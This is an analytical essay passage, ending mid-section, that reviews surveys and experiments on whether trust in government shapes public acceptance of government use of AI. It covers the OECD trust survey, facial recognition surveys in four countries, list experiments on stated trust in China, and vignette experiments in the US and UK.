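A University of Manchester review by Biały and colleagues concludes that several of the studies on public administration suggest that trust in AI depends on trust in the institutions that use it. Those studies are weaker evidence than this conclusion implies.

One of the studies, *Public Trust in Thailand's Government by Using Artificial Intelligence in Government Services* (Surapraseart and Phuengpha, 2024), surveyed residents of Yala, a city whose "smart city" project includes facial recognition, smart poles and an online marketplace. The residents had used the services and were asked about their trust in government before and after the services arrived. The study concludes that the AI services increased trust in government. The review summarises it as finding the opposite direction of influence, with trust in government AI depending largely on overall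 trust in government.

Even that conclusion is hard to assess. The paper gives no sample size or coefficients, and its survey covered only people who had used the services, which excluded residents who avoided them. If the conclusion is right, it is still not evidence that trust in government leads people to accept AI.

The evidence is more supportive in Taiwan, where Wang and colleagues did find signs of trust transfer. The Manchester review also describes a 2021 Taiwanese survey in which people with more confidence in government and companies were more accepting of AI in general. A Portuguese study in the review found other influences. People trusted AI in public administration more if they thought it was useful and felt they had some control over it.

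### Countries where few people trust the government

The British respondents seem to trust their government little. Their average trust was 2.84 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.57, so at most about 35% can have chosen 5 or higher, and the real share was probably well below that. The relation between trust and acceptance can therefore hold where most people do not trust the government. But the UK is rich and its public offices mostly work. A claimant in London who distrusts the cabinet may still expect the benefits office to pay on time and without a bribe. In a country where people expect neither, they might see AI as an improvement on the officials or as another tool for officials to abuse.

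No single-country survey from Latin America, Africa or eastern Europe seems to show whether people with less trust in government are less accepting of its AI. In the Manchester review, 28% of the studies are about the United States, and 8% to 10% each are about Germany, the United Kingdom and China. The review includes studies from Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia, but their respondents were students, trainee teachers and librarians. In two Mexican studies on public administration, the respondents were people who work in it.

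Polls from these regions do measure overall opinion of government AI. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista reports a survey in four Latin American countries that the polling company Ipsos ran for Luminate, a non-governmental organisation. In Argentina, 58% rejected the use of AI in government and judicial decisions. Some may have rejected it because they distrust the state, but people who trust the courts might also want human judges to stay in charge, so the overall percentage doesn't show whether distrust explains the result.

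Marica, in *Study: Most Romanians believe AI can reduce corruption in public institutions*, reports that 72% of respondents thought AI could help reduce corruption and make public institutions more transparent. Another poll from about the same time, reported in Romania Insider's *New survey shows rising polarization, low trust in Romania's democracy*, found that three in four people believed most politicians were corrupt. This could be a case of substitution, in which Romanians want AI because they distrust politicians, but the two results don't establish that.

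The two percentages cannot establish that, because they come from different people. Suppose both applied to the same 100 Romanians, so that 75 thought most politicians corrupt and 72 had hopes for AI. All 72 could be among the 75, with none of the other 25 hopeful about AI, which would fit substitution. Or all of the other 25 could be hopeful, along with 47 of the 75, which would fit trust transfer. Only a survey that asked the same people both questions could show which case is right.

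Romanian support is also more conditional than the headline figure suggests. About 27% supported AI in public administration if humans kept the final decision, and 44.5% said it should come with structural reforms and controls. The headline figure is probably the sum of these two answers, about 72%. According to DoingBusiness.ro, the survey sampled 800 working internet users aged 18 to 64 in towns and cities. It therefore excluded pensioners, the unemployed and everyone in the countryside, groups that include many of the people who depend most on public offices.

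In Africa, even the overall level of acceptance is largely unknown. Afrobarometer, a research network that surveys Africans about democracy and governance, has recently added questions about technology. *Connected and Concerned* (Asunka and English) summarises its main digital findings since 2024, on internet access, online security and privacy. In a telephone survey across seven countries, for example, 52% of internet users were concerned about the security of their personal information. Afrobarometer's account of that survey, *Africans are increasingly online* (2026), is also about internet use and digital safety. None of these findings concerns AI used by the state.

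If researchers do ask, they may find a weaker relation than in the UK simply because trust varies less from person to person. Where nearly everyone distrusts the government, differences in trust cannot predict much. In the Nigerian vaccine survey, 57% of respondents did not trust the government at all. A weak correlation in such a country would not show that distrust has no effect on acceptance, because distrust could be leading almost everyone to reject the AI.

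## Surveys across many countries: do high-trust countries accept more?

The OECD's 2025 trust survey provides the broadest evidence on this question. It covered 33 member countries and, for the first time, five applicants for membership (OECD, *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard*, 2026). Most countries had about 2,000 respondents. The OECD added a question about AI in all 33 members and in three of the applicants (Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania), but not in Brazil or Peru.

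### What people expect from government AI

Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve each of six outcomes. The OECD counts a rating of 6 or more as confident. On average, 43% were confident of getting services better tailored to individual needs, and 42% of lower costs. Fewer were confident that humans would keep the final say in critical areas (37%), or that agencies would treat people fairly (35%), be open about where they use AI (34%) or protect personal information (32%).

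The OECD then counted how many of the six outcomes each person was confident about. It found that 35% were confident about none, 25% about one or two, 19% about three or four, and 22% about five or six.

The OECD calls the 35% "very skeptical", which is too strong for some of them. The group also includes anyone who answered 5 or "don't know" to all six questions, and up to a quarter of respondents gave one of those answers to any one question.

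People can also expect good outcomes from AI without accepting its use. Someone may be confident that AI will cut costs and oppose it for that reason. An earlier OECD survey, from 2024, came closer to measuring acceptance. In that survey, 40% of respondents thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were unsure.

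### Sceptical Norway, hopeful Korea

People who trust their government more tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with higher trust are not reliably more optimistic. The OECD names eight countries where more than 40% of people had low confidence in government AI, and two where positive expectations were notably common. The table illustrates the point by comparing these results with the share of people in each country who trust the national government.

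| Country | Trust the national government | View of government AI | Source of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 62% | Positive | Commercial online panel |
| Iceland | 59% | Sceptical | Separate national survey |
| Norway | 57% | Sceptical | Separate national survey |
| Korea | 51% | Positive | Commercial online panel |
| Ireland | 44% | Sceptical | Separate national survey |
| Estonia | 37% | Sceptical | Commercial online panel |
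| United Kingdom | 33% | Sceptical | Commercial online panel |
| Latvia | 27% | Sceptical | Commercial online panel |
| Slovakia | 23% | Sceptical | Commercial online panel |
| Bulgaria | 16% | Sceptical | Commercial online panel |

Trust in government averages 37% across the eight sceptical countries, close to the OECD average of 40%. The eight include Norway and Iceland, which are among the most trusting countries in the survey, and Bulgaria, which is the least trusting. Estonia's scepticism is surprising because its people are used to digital government.

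The last column of the table weakens this evidence. According to the OECD's *Technical details about the data collection and regression analysis*, most countries used online panels of people who had signed up to take market research surveys. Such people are probably more comfortable with technology than average. Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Mexico and Norway ran their own surveys instead, and Norway let some people answer on paper. Iceland, Ireland and Norway are also the only sceptical countries in the table with above-average trust. Without them, the two hopeful countries have high trust and the other five sceptical ones have low trust, which is what trust transfer predicts. The different methods may not be the reason, since Finland and Mexico are not on the sceptical list, but they make the best-known counterexamples less certain.

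Comparing groups of countries avoids most of this problem. In Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania, which all used the commercial panels, an average of 23% trust the national government, 17 percentage points below the OECD average. Yet people there are almost as optimistic about government AI as people in the member countries. In the three countries, 37% expect none of the six outcomes, compared with 35% in the member countries, and 22% expect five or six in both groups.

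National trust can also change faster than attitudes to technology probably do. The OECD reports that between 2023 and 2025, trust rose from 36% to 59% in Iceland and from 37% to 51% in Korea. Korea's interior minister credited the new government, according to Financial News' *Government of South Korea ranks 6th in OECD trust survey* (2026). The two countries had almost equal trust in 2023 but were eight points apart in 2025, so how they compare depends on the survey year. The OECD had not yet asked its AI question in 2023, so its surveys can't show whether Koreans became more hopeful about government AI as their trust rose. Repeating the question in the next survey would help to show whether trust and hopefulness change together.

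The OECD describes the relation across countries in words and does not give a correlation. With only 33 member countries, a correlation would have to be about 0.34 or higher to be distinguishable from zero, so a modest positive relation could exist without showing up clearly.

### How the two levels can diverge

An invented example shows how trusting people can accept AI more in every country while trusting countries accept it less.

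| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the government | 70% | 30% |
| Acceptance among people who trust it | 40% | 60% |
| Acceptance among everyone else | 20% | 40% |
| Acceptance overall | 34% | 46% |

Suppose 70% of people in country A trust the government, compared with 30% in country B. In country A, 40% of trusting people and 20% of distrusting people accept the state's use of AI. In country B, the figures are 60% and 40%. Acceptance is 20 points higher among trusting people in both countries, but overall acceptance is 34% in country A and 46% in country B, because both groups are more accepting in country B. Someone who saw only the national averages might conclude that distrust makes people accept AI, a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

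The example also shows that national trust may matter little. If the gap in acceptance between people who trust the government and those who don't is the same everywhere, a country's overall acceptance equals acceptance among people without trust, plus the gap multiplied by the share who trust. Countries A and B differ by 40 points in trust, so a 20-point gap gives country A an advantage of only 8 points. Country B's acceptance among people without trust is 20 points higher, which outweighs that advantage.

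The widest difference among OECD members in 2025 is also 40 points, between Switzerland (62%) and France (22%). The same calculation gives about 3 points for the 17-point difference between the members and the three applicants. The small difference in optimism between those groups is therefore compatible with a substantial gap between individuals, but also with no gap.

Knowledge of AI is one of several things that could set a country's starting level. About three in ten people who say they understand AI well expect five or six of the outcomes, compared with about one in ten of those unfamiliar with it. Confidence in regulation is another. The OECD asked how likely it was that the national government would regulate new technologies appropriately, and on average 42% thought it likely. The share was 60% in Switzerland and 54% in Korea, but only 33% in Estonia, 30% in Ireland, 28% in Slovakia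 and 26% in Latvia. In Ireland, more people than average trust the government, but fewer than average expect it to regulate technology well. Confidence in regulation fits these six countries better than trust does, though six hand-picked cases are weak evidence.

### What the OECD's regression measures

The OECD used a regression to find out which opinions go with optimism about government AI, measured as how many of the six outcomes a person is confident about. The predictors include trust in the national government, trust in the civil service, satisfaction with administrative services and opinions on every aspect of governance in the survey. The regression controls for knowledge of AI, education, demographic characteristics and country. Controlling for country means comparing people with others in the same country, so the results describe only the individual-level relation.

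People who thought the government would regulate new technologies appropriately were confident about 0.75 more outcomes than otherwise similar people. This was the largest coefficient for any opinion about governance. Confidence that the government balances the interests of present and future generations added 0.40, belief that the country would cut its greenhouse gas emissions added 0.39, and belief that agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes added 0.25. Trust in the national government and trust in the civil service were also associated with more optimism, but less strongly than the opinions about generations and emissions.

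For comparison, people who could explain AI to others were confident about 0.74 more outcomes than people who did not know what it was, and men were confident about 0.21 more than women.

The OECD concludes that views of regulation have the greatest effect on attitudes to AI in government. But the survey questions measuring the two are so similar that a large coefficient would be likely even without any effect. The regulation question gives AI as its example of a new technology and asks whether the national government will handle it appropriately. The outcome questions ask whether government agencies will use AI well. All of them use the same scale and the same threshold for a positive answer. Someone who thinks the government will probably handle AI well would give high answers throughout.

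The result for greenhouse gases helps show how much the measures may overlap. Cutting emissions has nothing to do with AI, and the question asks about the country's success without mentioning the government. Yet its coefficient is about half as large as the one for regulating technology. The OECD's explanation is that people may be judging whether the government can handle difficult problems in general. Some people may also be optimistic about everything or prefer to give high numbers. Under any of these explanations, the AI questions partly measure something other than attitudes to AI.

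Measurement overlap probably makes the link between trust and optimism look stronger than it is, while the other predictors in the regression make it look weaker. The regression compares people who differ in trust but hold the same opinions about how the government regulates technology, handles data, uses evidence and so on. Few people trust the government for reasons unrelated to any of these opinions. In its separate analysis of trust, the OECD treats 27 such opinions as possible drivers, including the belief that the government will regulate AI appropriately.

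These opinions could be confounders, mediators or both, as could attitudes to AI in the British and Japanese surveys. The OECD says that trust and these opinions probably affect each other. The small coefficient on trust therefore does not show that trust matters less than regulation.

The OECD could easily check some of this with the existing data. It could run the regression with and without the opinions about governance, as Pickering and colleagues did with attitudes to AI. It could also analyse the six outcomes separately, since some, such as lower costs, depend mostly on the technology and others, such as fair treatment, on the agencies using it. If trust predicted confidence in fairness but not in savings, measurement overlap would be the likely reason.

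The regression also gives only one average for all 33 members, so it cannot show whether trust matters more or less in low-trust states such as Chile and Latvia. A regulator there would find a separate estimate for each country more useful.

### Facial recognition in four countries

Questions about a particular technology leave less room for people to answer with their general opinion of the government. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) surveyed 6,633 people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in August and September 2019 about facial recognition, which matches a face in an image or video to a person's identity. It analysed the answers of the 6,099 who had heard of the technology.

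| Share who accept facial recognition | China | UK | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In general | 67% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| For government use | 51% | 42% | 37% | 38% |
| If the central government manages it | 60% | 47% | 35% | 37% |
| If private companies manage it | 17% | 20% | 30% | 15% |

In China, acceptance of facial recognition was 43 points higher when the central government ran it than when private companies did. In the United States, the difference was only 5 points. This fits trust transfer if Chinese people trust their government more than Americans trust theirs. But China's lead over the other countries was smaller for government use than for facial recognition in general. Much of the high acceptance in China must therefore come from something other than trust in the state, such as people liking facial recognition on their phones.

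Kostka herself mainly credits familiarity. In Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?* (2020), she reports that about 78% of the Chinese respondents had knowingly encountered facial recognition, compared with 45% of the Germans. She also mentions government propaganda, and resignation among people who feel helpless against surveillance. A resigned person may tell a pollster that they accept a system they don't support, because they see no point in objecting.

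Four countries are too few to separate trust from familiarity, wealth, history and everything else that differs between them. The individual-level results are more informative. The 2021 analysis left out trust in government, but a follow-up included it. In *Under big brother's watchful eye*, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2023) found that people who trusted government institutions were generally more willing to accept facial recognition in public places. Privacy concerns had a bigger influence than trust in all four countries.

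Views of the particular institution may matter too. Robin Guohuibin Li analysed a 2021 survey of 4,679 Americans about police use of facial recognition in five situations, including protests and large events. Arizona State University's *Publication Alert on Citizen Perceptions of Facial Recognition Technology Use* reports that people's views of institutional integrity and ability predicted how acceptable they found this use. These are two of the three parts of trustworthiness, though the survey measured only perceptions of them.

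American opinion has changed since the 2019 figures. Morning Consult (2025) found that 41% of registered voters thought their personal information was not secure when facial recognition captured it, significantly fewer than in 2019. Trust in the federal government also fell for at least part of that period, from 40% in 2022 to 33% in 2025, according to the Partnership for Public Service. Worry about a technology can evidently fade while trust in government falls. But the question about security covered companies as well as the state, so worry may have faded simply because people got used to unlocking their phones with their faces.

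### Digital doubters

Average acceptance can hide the people who object. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023) combined the facial recognition survey with a 2020 survey on contact-tracing apps and a 2018 survey on China's social credit systems. These systems are a patchwork of government schemes that reward or punish people and companies for their conduct. For example, someone who ignores a court judgment may be unable to buy a plane ticket. Some schemes use facial recognition, but others involve little technology, so the systems only partly count as AI used by the state.

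Kostka reports that 32% of German respondents opposed facial recognition, compared with 26% in the United States, 23% in the United Kingdom and 9% in China. Only 2% of Chinese respondents opposed social credit. Kostka counts neutral respondents as well as opponents as "digital doubters", because people in China may choose the neutral answer to hide their doubts. By that measure, 34% of Chinese respondents doubted facial recognition and 21% doubted social credit.

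People who trusted their government less were more likely to be doubters. For social credit, the relation was strongest among people with no confidence in the government. For contact-tracing apps, it appeared in China, Germany and the United States. Among individuals, the relation therefore seems to hold under very different political systems.

Many doubters did not believe that the technology worked, though, and this set them apart more than trust did. The best predictor of strong doubt about social credit was the belief that it did not help make companies follow regulations, which multiplied the odds of opposition by nine. Distrust may contribute to such beliefs, since a person who thinks officials are incompetent will expect their systems to fail. If so, Kostka's models understate the role of trust, and the OECD's regression may do so for the same reason.

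All three surveys recruited people through apps and websites, often offering small rewards such as vouchers. People who avoid digital technology would rarely have seen the invitation, so the share of doubters is probably higher than reported in all four countries.

### Can stated trust be believed in an authoritarian state?

People in an authoritarian state may say they trust the government because they fear the consequences of saying otherwise. Researchers call this preference falsification, and Kostka warns that it may have affected the Chinese answers.

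A list experiment is one way to measure whether people misstate their trust in government when asked directly. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. People in the first group read a few harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the second group do the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement, such as "I trust the government". Nobody can tell from one person's total whether that person agreed with the sensitive statement, but the difference between the two groups' averages shows roughly what share did. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 60% agree with the sensitive one. Researchers then compare this with the share who say so when asked directly.

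In China, people express much more support for the regime when asked directly than in list experiments. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four list experiments on common measures of regime support and found that direct questions produced 24.5 to 26.5 points more support. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that over 90% of people supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. Even the list estimates may be too high, because some people may not believe that the list protects them.

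The difference is smaller in some autocracies. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, used list experiments in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Putin at about 80%, within 10 points of the figure from direct questions. Applying the same correction to all authoritarian states would therefore be wrong.

None of these experiments asked about AI. But if Chinese respondents overstated their acceptance of facial recognition by 25 points, the true figure would be 42% instead of 67%, below the United Kingdom and the United States. The real overstatement is probably smaller, because criticising a technology that private companies also use is less risky than criticising the party. Chinese respondents also accepted government use less readily than facial recognition in general, which is hard to explain if fear shaped their answers.

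Only 2% of Chinese respondents opposed social credit, while 9% opposed facial recognition. One reason could be that social credit is a government programme, so opposing it may feel more dangerous. Kostka offers another explanation, that people notice the collection of their faces more than the collection of other data. The reaction to a "civility code" in Suzhou suggests that surveys miss some of the opposition. The city introduced the code as part of its social credit system, but dropped it within days because the public was so hostile to it.

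Preference falsification can also create a false relation between trust and acceptance within a country. Suppose 60 of 100 people trust the government and 40 do not, and half of each group accept its AI, so trust makes no difference. Now suppose 20 of the distrustful people are afraid and give the approved answer to both questions. The survey will show 80 people who trust the government, of whom 50 (about 63%) accept its AI. Of the 20 who admit their distrust, 10 (50%) accept it, so fear alone has produced a gap of about 13 points.

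The bias can also go the other way. If frightened people claim to trust the government but answer honestly about the technology, many who claim trust won't have it, and a real relation between trust and acceptance will look weaker. Without a list experiment that covers both trust and AI, researchers can't tell which bias is larger in the Chinese surveys. The relations Kostka found in Germany and the United States are therefore better evidence for trust transfer than the ones in China.

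## Experiments that vary the agency or the description of the AI

People who trust their government tend to be somewhat more accepting of its AI, but surveys cannot show that trust is the reason, because a regression controls only for confounders that researchers measured. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning respondents to read about an AI system run by one agency or about the same system run by another. With enough respondents, the two groups will be alike on average in every other way, including ways nobody thought to measure. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the agency must be the cause.

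Trust in government is hard to assign at random because it builds up over years of news, elections and dealings with officials. Researchers can ask people to read something that raises or lowers their trust a little, but a story about corrupt ministers, for example, might also make readers pessimistic about new projects in general. If those readers then supported AI less, lower trust might not be the reason. Most experiments therefore vary something simpler, such as which agency uses the AI or what people read about it.

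Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, came close to varying trust itself. They found that people in Russia, Germany, Turkey, the United States and Estonia were less supportive of digital governance tools when they were aware that the government might misuse them. Such a warning probably lowers confidence in the government's intentions, so the result fits trust transfer. But it also makes people aware that the tools can be abused, and someone who trusts the present government completely might still oppose a tool that a later one could misuse.

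### The sheriff and the FBI

Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, tested whether it matters who uses the AI. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out whichever comparison happens to look interesting afterwards. Between November 2021 and January 2022, 4,198 Americans read about a law enforcement agency that was considering a new AI tool. The description varied in three ways, which gave eight versions:

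- The agency was either the local sheriff's office or the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which is national.
- The tool either predicted where crime was likely to occur or reviewed cases for signs of misconduct by officers.
- Half the versions added that the agency did not yet have enough resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

Every version also mentioned critics who argue that such systems may make errors and violate privacy. Respondents then answered four questions on five-point scales. The table shows how much higher the answers were for the sheriff than for the FBI.

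| Question | Difference in points | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agency to use the tool responsibly | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Willingness to pay more tax for it | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Willingness to share personal data to improve it | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Support for the plan to use it | 0.07 | 0.06 |

People clearly trusted the sheriff more than the FBI with the AI, but they were barely more supportive of the sheriff's plan. Average support was 2.84 for the sheriff's plan and 2.76 for the FBI's, both slightly toward opposition. A gap that small could be due to chance.

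Overlap between the measures probably explains some of the difference between the two results. People who trust the sheriff more than the FBI would presumably also trust the sheriff more with other equipment, such as a helicopter. Every version of the description included the AI, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 0.27 points is related to AI. The question about support is closer to acceptance, and the effect on support was only about a quarter as large. If the choice of agency affected support only through trust, an extra point of trust raised support by about a quarter of a point, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 0.6.

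The agency mattered more than the purpose of the tool. On average, respondents reacted almost identically to AI that predicts crime and AI that checks on officers. Both tools were AI for law enforcement, so this does not mean the agency matters more than the technology. Purpose seems to matter more when the purposes differ more widely. *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?* (Raviv, 2025) reports American experiments covering policing, sentencing and welfare, in which people were more willing to accept algorithms in decisions meant to help someone.

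Much of the sheriff's advantage over the FBI comes from Republicans, who trusted the sheriff with the AI about 0.6 points more. Strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less than the FBI. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so some respondents may have been reacting to party rather than to how local the agency was. Either way, respondents' views of the agency seem to have carried over to its use of AI.

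Another result fits trust transfer less well. Democrats rated their feelings towards the police about 16 points lower than Republicans did on a 100-point scale, yet they supported police AI more. Average support for using AI to predict crime was 2.99 among strong Democrats and 2.70 among strong Republicans. Schiff and colleagues suggest that Democrats may simply like AI more, or may prefer the risk of a biased algorithm to that of a biased officer. The second explanation would be a case of substitution. But researchers cannot assign party at random, so this comparison has the same weaknesses as an ordinary survey.

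Telling people that the agency lacked resources and expertise made no detectable difference to any of the four answers. This statement concerned ability, one of the three parts of trustworthiness, but its wording was mild because the agency also said it hoped to have the resources and expertise in future. An agency that is not ready to use AI may get as much support as one that is.

### From AI to trust in government

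Wuttke and colleagues studied the opposite direction, varying the AI and measuring trust in government. They based their predictions on principal-agent theory, a theory of delegation. A principal, such as a homeowner, gives a task to an agent, such as a builder, who knows more about the task and whom the principal cannot fully supervise. A human agent may neglect the principal's wishes out of self-interest. An AI system has no such motive in this theory, but biased data or a badly defined objective can still cause it to do something the principal didn't want.

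In a democracy, citizens are the ultimate principal. Wuttke and colleagues identify three ways in which they can lose control when officials delegate work to AI:

- Assessability: nobody can tell how the system reaches its decisions.
- Dependency: the agency loses the staff and skills it would need to stop using the system.
- Contestability: people have no practical way to challenge a decision.

A capable system makes these problems worse, because an agency that saves money with AI will tend to use more of it and keep fewer experts. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success". Efficiency gains increase support at first, and the loss of control only becomes clear later.

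To test the predictions, they recruited British adults from an online panel and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read a description of tax administration, welfare applications and bail decisions. For each service, the person saw one of five versions, chosen at random. In one, officials did the work. In another, AI brought benefits such as faster decisions and lower costs. The other three described the same benefits and then one of the three problems.

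After each description, respondents rated their trust in government and their sense that they were losing control over decisions, both from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in government | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits but little chance to challenge it | 2.76 | 5.36 |
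| AI with benefits but no way to assess it | 2.66 | 5.43 |

When people were told only about the benefits of AI, their trust rose by half a point, even though they also felt less in control. Mentioning any of the three problems as well lowered trust by about a full point, to half a point below its level when officials did the work. People seem to have tolerated feeling less in control as long as the service improved.

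In the version where officials did the work, 45% wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 23% in the version where AI was already working well. This does not necessarily mean that acceptance fell, because the question asked whether the state should use more AI, less, or the same amount, and people who had just read about a successful system could reasonably answer "just right". The other three versions are easier to interpret, because between 66% and 71% of people wanted less AI.

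Views also depended on the service. Wuttke and colleagues modelled each service separately and estimated that, after reading about officials doing the work, about 55% of people wanted more AI for welfare, 45% for tax and 32% for bail. People seem more cautious about AI when someone's liberty is at stake.

The descriptions favored the AI. In the welfare version, officials took four to six weeks to process a standard application and sometimes overlooked documents, while the AI often approved simple cases within 24 hours. The gain in trust was largest for welfare, at 0.67 points, compared with 0.41 for tax and 0.38 for bail. Respondents may have trusted the government more because the service was better, regardless of who provided it. A version with fast, accurate officials would have shown whether the AI itself made any difference.

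All three problems could lower trust even without AI. In the dependency version for tax, the government had laid off so many auditors that the rest could hardly check the AI's decisions, and the contestability version ended with "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". A human-run tax office that nobody could challenge would presumably lower trust too, but none of the versions described one. The experiment therefore shows that people trust a government less when it runs a service without accountability, but not that AI makes this worse. The result fits the finding of *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (2025) that explanations, notice, hearings and human supervision make government algorithms more acceptable.

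Wuttke and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they describe the effects as robust across all three services. For welfare, dependency and the lack of a practical way to challenge decisions lowered trust by only 0.24 and 0.20 points, and neither effect is distinguishable from zero. Trust was already lower, at 2.97, among people who read about the slow welfare officials, so a flawed AI may not have looked much worse.

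Some people may also have rated an imagined government rather than the real one, because they were asked how far one could trust the government "in this country" just after imagining that their country's services worked in a certain way. The effects on real trust are probably smaller and may fade quickly, since each person answered immediately after reading.

### Experience with algorithms, and information about them

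Using AI might change people's views more than reading about an imaginary tax office. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested this with real paid work, in an experiment described in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). In February 2023, they recruited American workers on an online platform for small jobs, and 1,502 completed the study.

The workers first said whether they would support using algorithms instead of people for public decisions, such as where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and who should receive food aid. Most were opposed, especially when the decision could punish someone. A few days later, each worker learned whether they had got a job paying $3 or a less attractive one paying $1. Some were told that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a member of staff had. The assignment was actually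 random, and both jobs consisted of rating the tone of eight comments by experts. Depending on the group, the comments were mostly favourable to AI, mostly unfavourable, or about fashion.

Four to seven days after the job, what seemed to be a different employer asked the workers again about algorithms in public decisions. Working under an algorithm did not affect their answers, even among those it had denied the better job. Workers who had an algorithm as a boss were less satisfied and put in less effort, so they had noticed it, but they didn't apply the experience to government.

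Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read favourable comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. Favourable comments also increased support among workers who were initially sceptical. But the comments hardly changed views on using AI for decisions about parole and restraining orders.

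A private employer used the algorithm in this study. A government algorithm that refuses someone a visa or a benefit might have more effect, and Margalit and Raviv suggest testing that next. But eight short comments in their study shifted opinions about government AI for several days, which indicates that those opinions are not very firm, at least outside criminal justice.

Biały and colleagues, by contrast, describe a 2023 Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI did little to change people's trust or their support for a policy. Their existing trust in government or in AI was a better predictor. One possible reason is that Margalit and Raviv's comments described what AI can do, such as make more accurate decisions. People may mainly have to take the government's word for a general assurance of ethics, which would not persuade those who distrust the government.

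### How much of the correlation could come from AI use

Part of the link between trust and acceptance might exist because the government's use of AI can change trust in government. Someone who hears that an algorithm wrongly cut off people's benefits may come to both distrust the government and oppose its AI. A survey would then find that distrustful people are less accepting of AI, even if their distrust did not affect their acceptance.

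A rough calculation suggests that hearing about harmful government AI explains only a small part of the link between trust and acceptance. Suppose that one in ten people has heard of such a system, and that hearing about it lowers trust by half a point, as in the British experiment, and acceptance by a full standard deviation, which would be a very large drop. This would produce a correlation of only about 0.03 between trust and acceptance. In the British survey by Pickering and colleagues, the comparable figure for simple tasks was 0.15.

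If half the population had heard of the system, the correlation would rise to about 0.09, the maximum under these assumptions. As more people hear of it, they become more alike again, until everyone has heard and the system no longer creates any difference between them. A scandal that reaches the whole country could therefore lower average trust and acceptance considerably without adding much to the correlation between individuals.

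Half the population is far too high a figure for Britain in 2024, when few people had knowingly dealt with government AI. In the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, the descriptions explained only 8% of the variation in trust, although respondents had to spend at least 30 seconds on each one. Stable differences between respondents explained about half of the variation, so most of what makes one person more trusting than another evidently has nothing to do with AI.

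The calculation leaves out one kind of reverse causation. People who like technology may think better of any government that adopts it, and people who fear it may think worse of one that does, even if they haven't heard of a particular system. The experiments don't show how strong this effect is, but it should grow as more people realise that their government uses AI.

### Ways to test whether trust changes acceptance

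Even if most reverse causation were ruled out, trust might not affect acceptance, because some other characteristic could explain both. Research on redistribution shows why this is a serious possibility. For decades, political scientists have found that people who trust the government more also support public spending more, and many concluded that trust was the cause. *Political trust and redistribution preferences* (Devine, 2024) tested this in four British survey experiments with nearly 7,000 people. Some read an anonymous scientist's account of working with a competent and honest government, some read a negative version, and others read about working in a bookshop.

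The accounts changed trust by about a third of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters, but had no detectable effect on whether people wanted more spending on pensions, health care or unemployment benefits. Peyton (2020), in *Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?*, got the same result in three experiments that used information about political corruption to change trust.

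Devine also analysed 19 years of interviews with about 12,600 people in Switzerland. Those who trusted the federal government more were slightly more supportive of social spending. But when a person's trust rose or fell, their views on spending stayed much the same. Higher trust therefore did not seem to cause the greater support, although the correlation was lasting.

The same could be true of government AI. But people have had much longer to form opinions about pensions than about AI, and Margalit and Raviv's results suggest that opinions about AI are easier to change. Trust may have more influence when people have little else to base their opinions on.

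Devine's method would work for AI with few changes. After reading the scientist's account, which should not mention technology, people would say whether they support AI in a benefits office and in a bank. If the negative account lowered support only for the benefits office, distrust of the government would be the likely reason. If it lowered support for both, it would probably have made people gloomier in general.

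Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the account changed trust by 0.35 standard deviations, about as much as the descriptions in the British experiment did, and the whole British correlation of 0.15 were causal. Support for AI would then change by only about 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting a change that small four times out of five would take around 5,700 people in each group, so a null result from a survey of 1,000 would be only weak evidence that trust has no effect.

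Interviewing the same people before and after a real event would test the effects of larger and longer-lasting changes in trust. A change of government would suit this design, because trust in government usually rises among the winning party's supporters and falls among the losing party's, while the tax office keeps the same software. If trust affects acceptance, the winners' acceptance of that software should rise relative to the losers'. Researchers would need to ask about systems that neither party had campaigned on, since voters might otherwise follow their party's position.

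A scandal could also help, depending on what it is about. If ministers take bribes and people then accept government AI less, distrust has probably carried over. If an algorithm wrongly accuses people of fraud, acceptance would fall whether or not trust affects it, so that scandal would mainly help measure how AI affects trust. Researchers can't schedule either kind, and interviews that start afterwards come too late. The practical solution is to add a question or two about government AI to a long-running panel that already asks about trust, such as the Swiss one.

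## Studies that ask people to choose between AI and human officials

A study that tests substitution well has to specify the person AI would replace and measure how much people trust that person. The polls that made the idea popular did not measure trust.

### The IE University polls

In January 2019, the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University surveyed 2,576 adults in eight European countries. According to its report, *European Tech Insights 2019*, 25% were somewhat or totally in favour of "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country".

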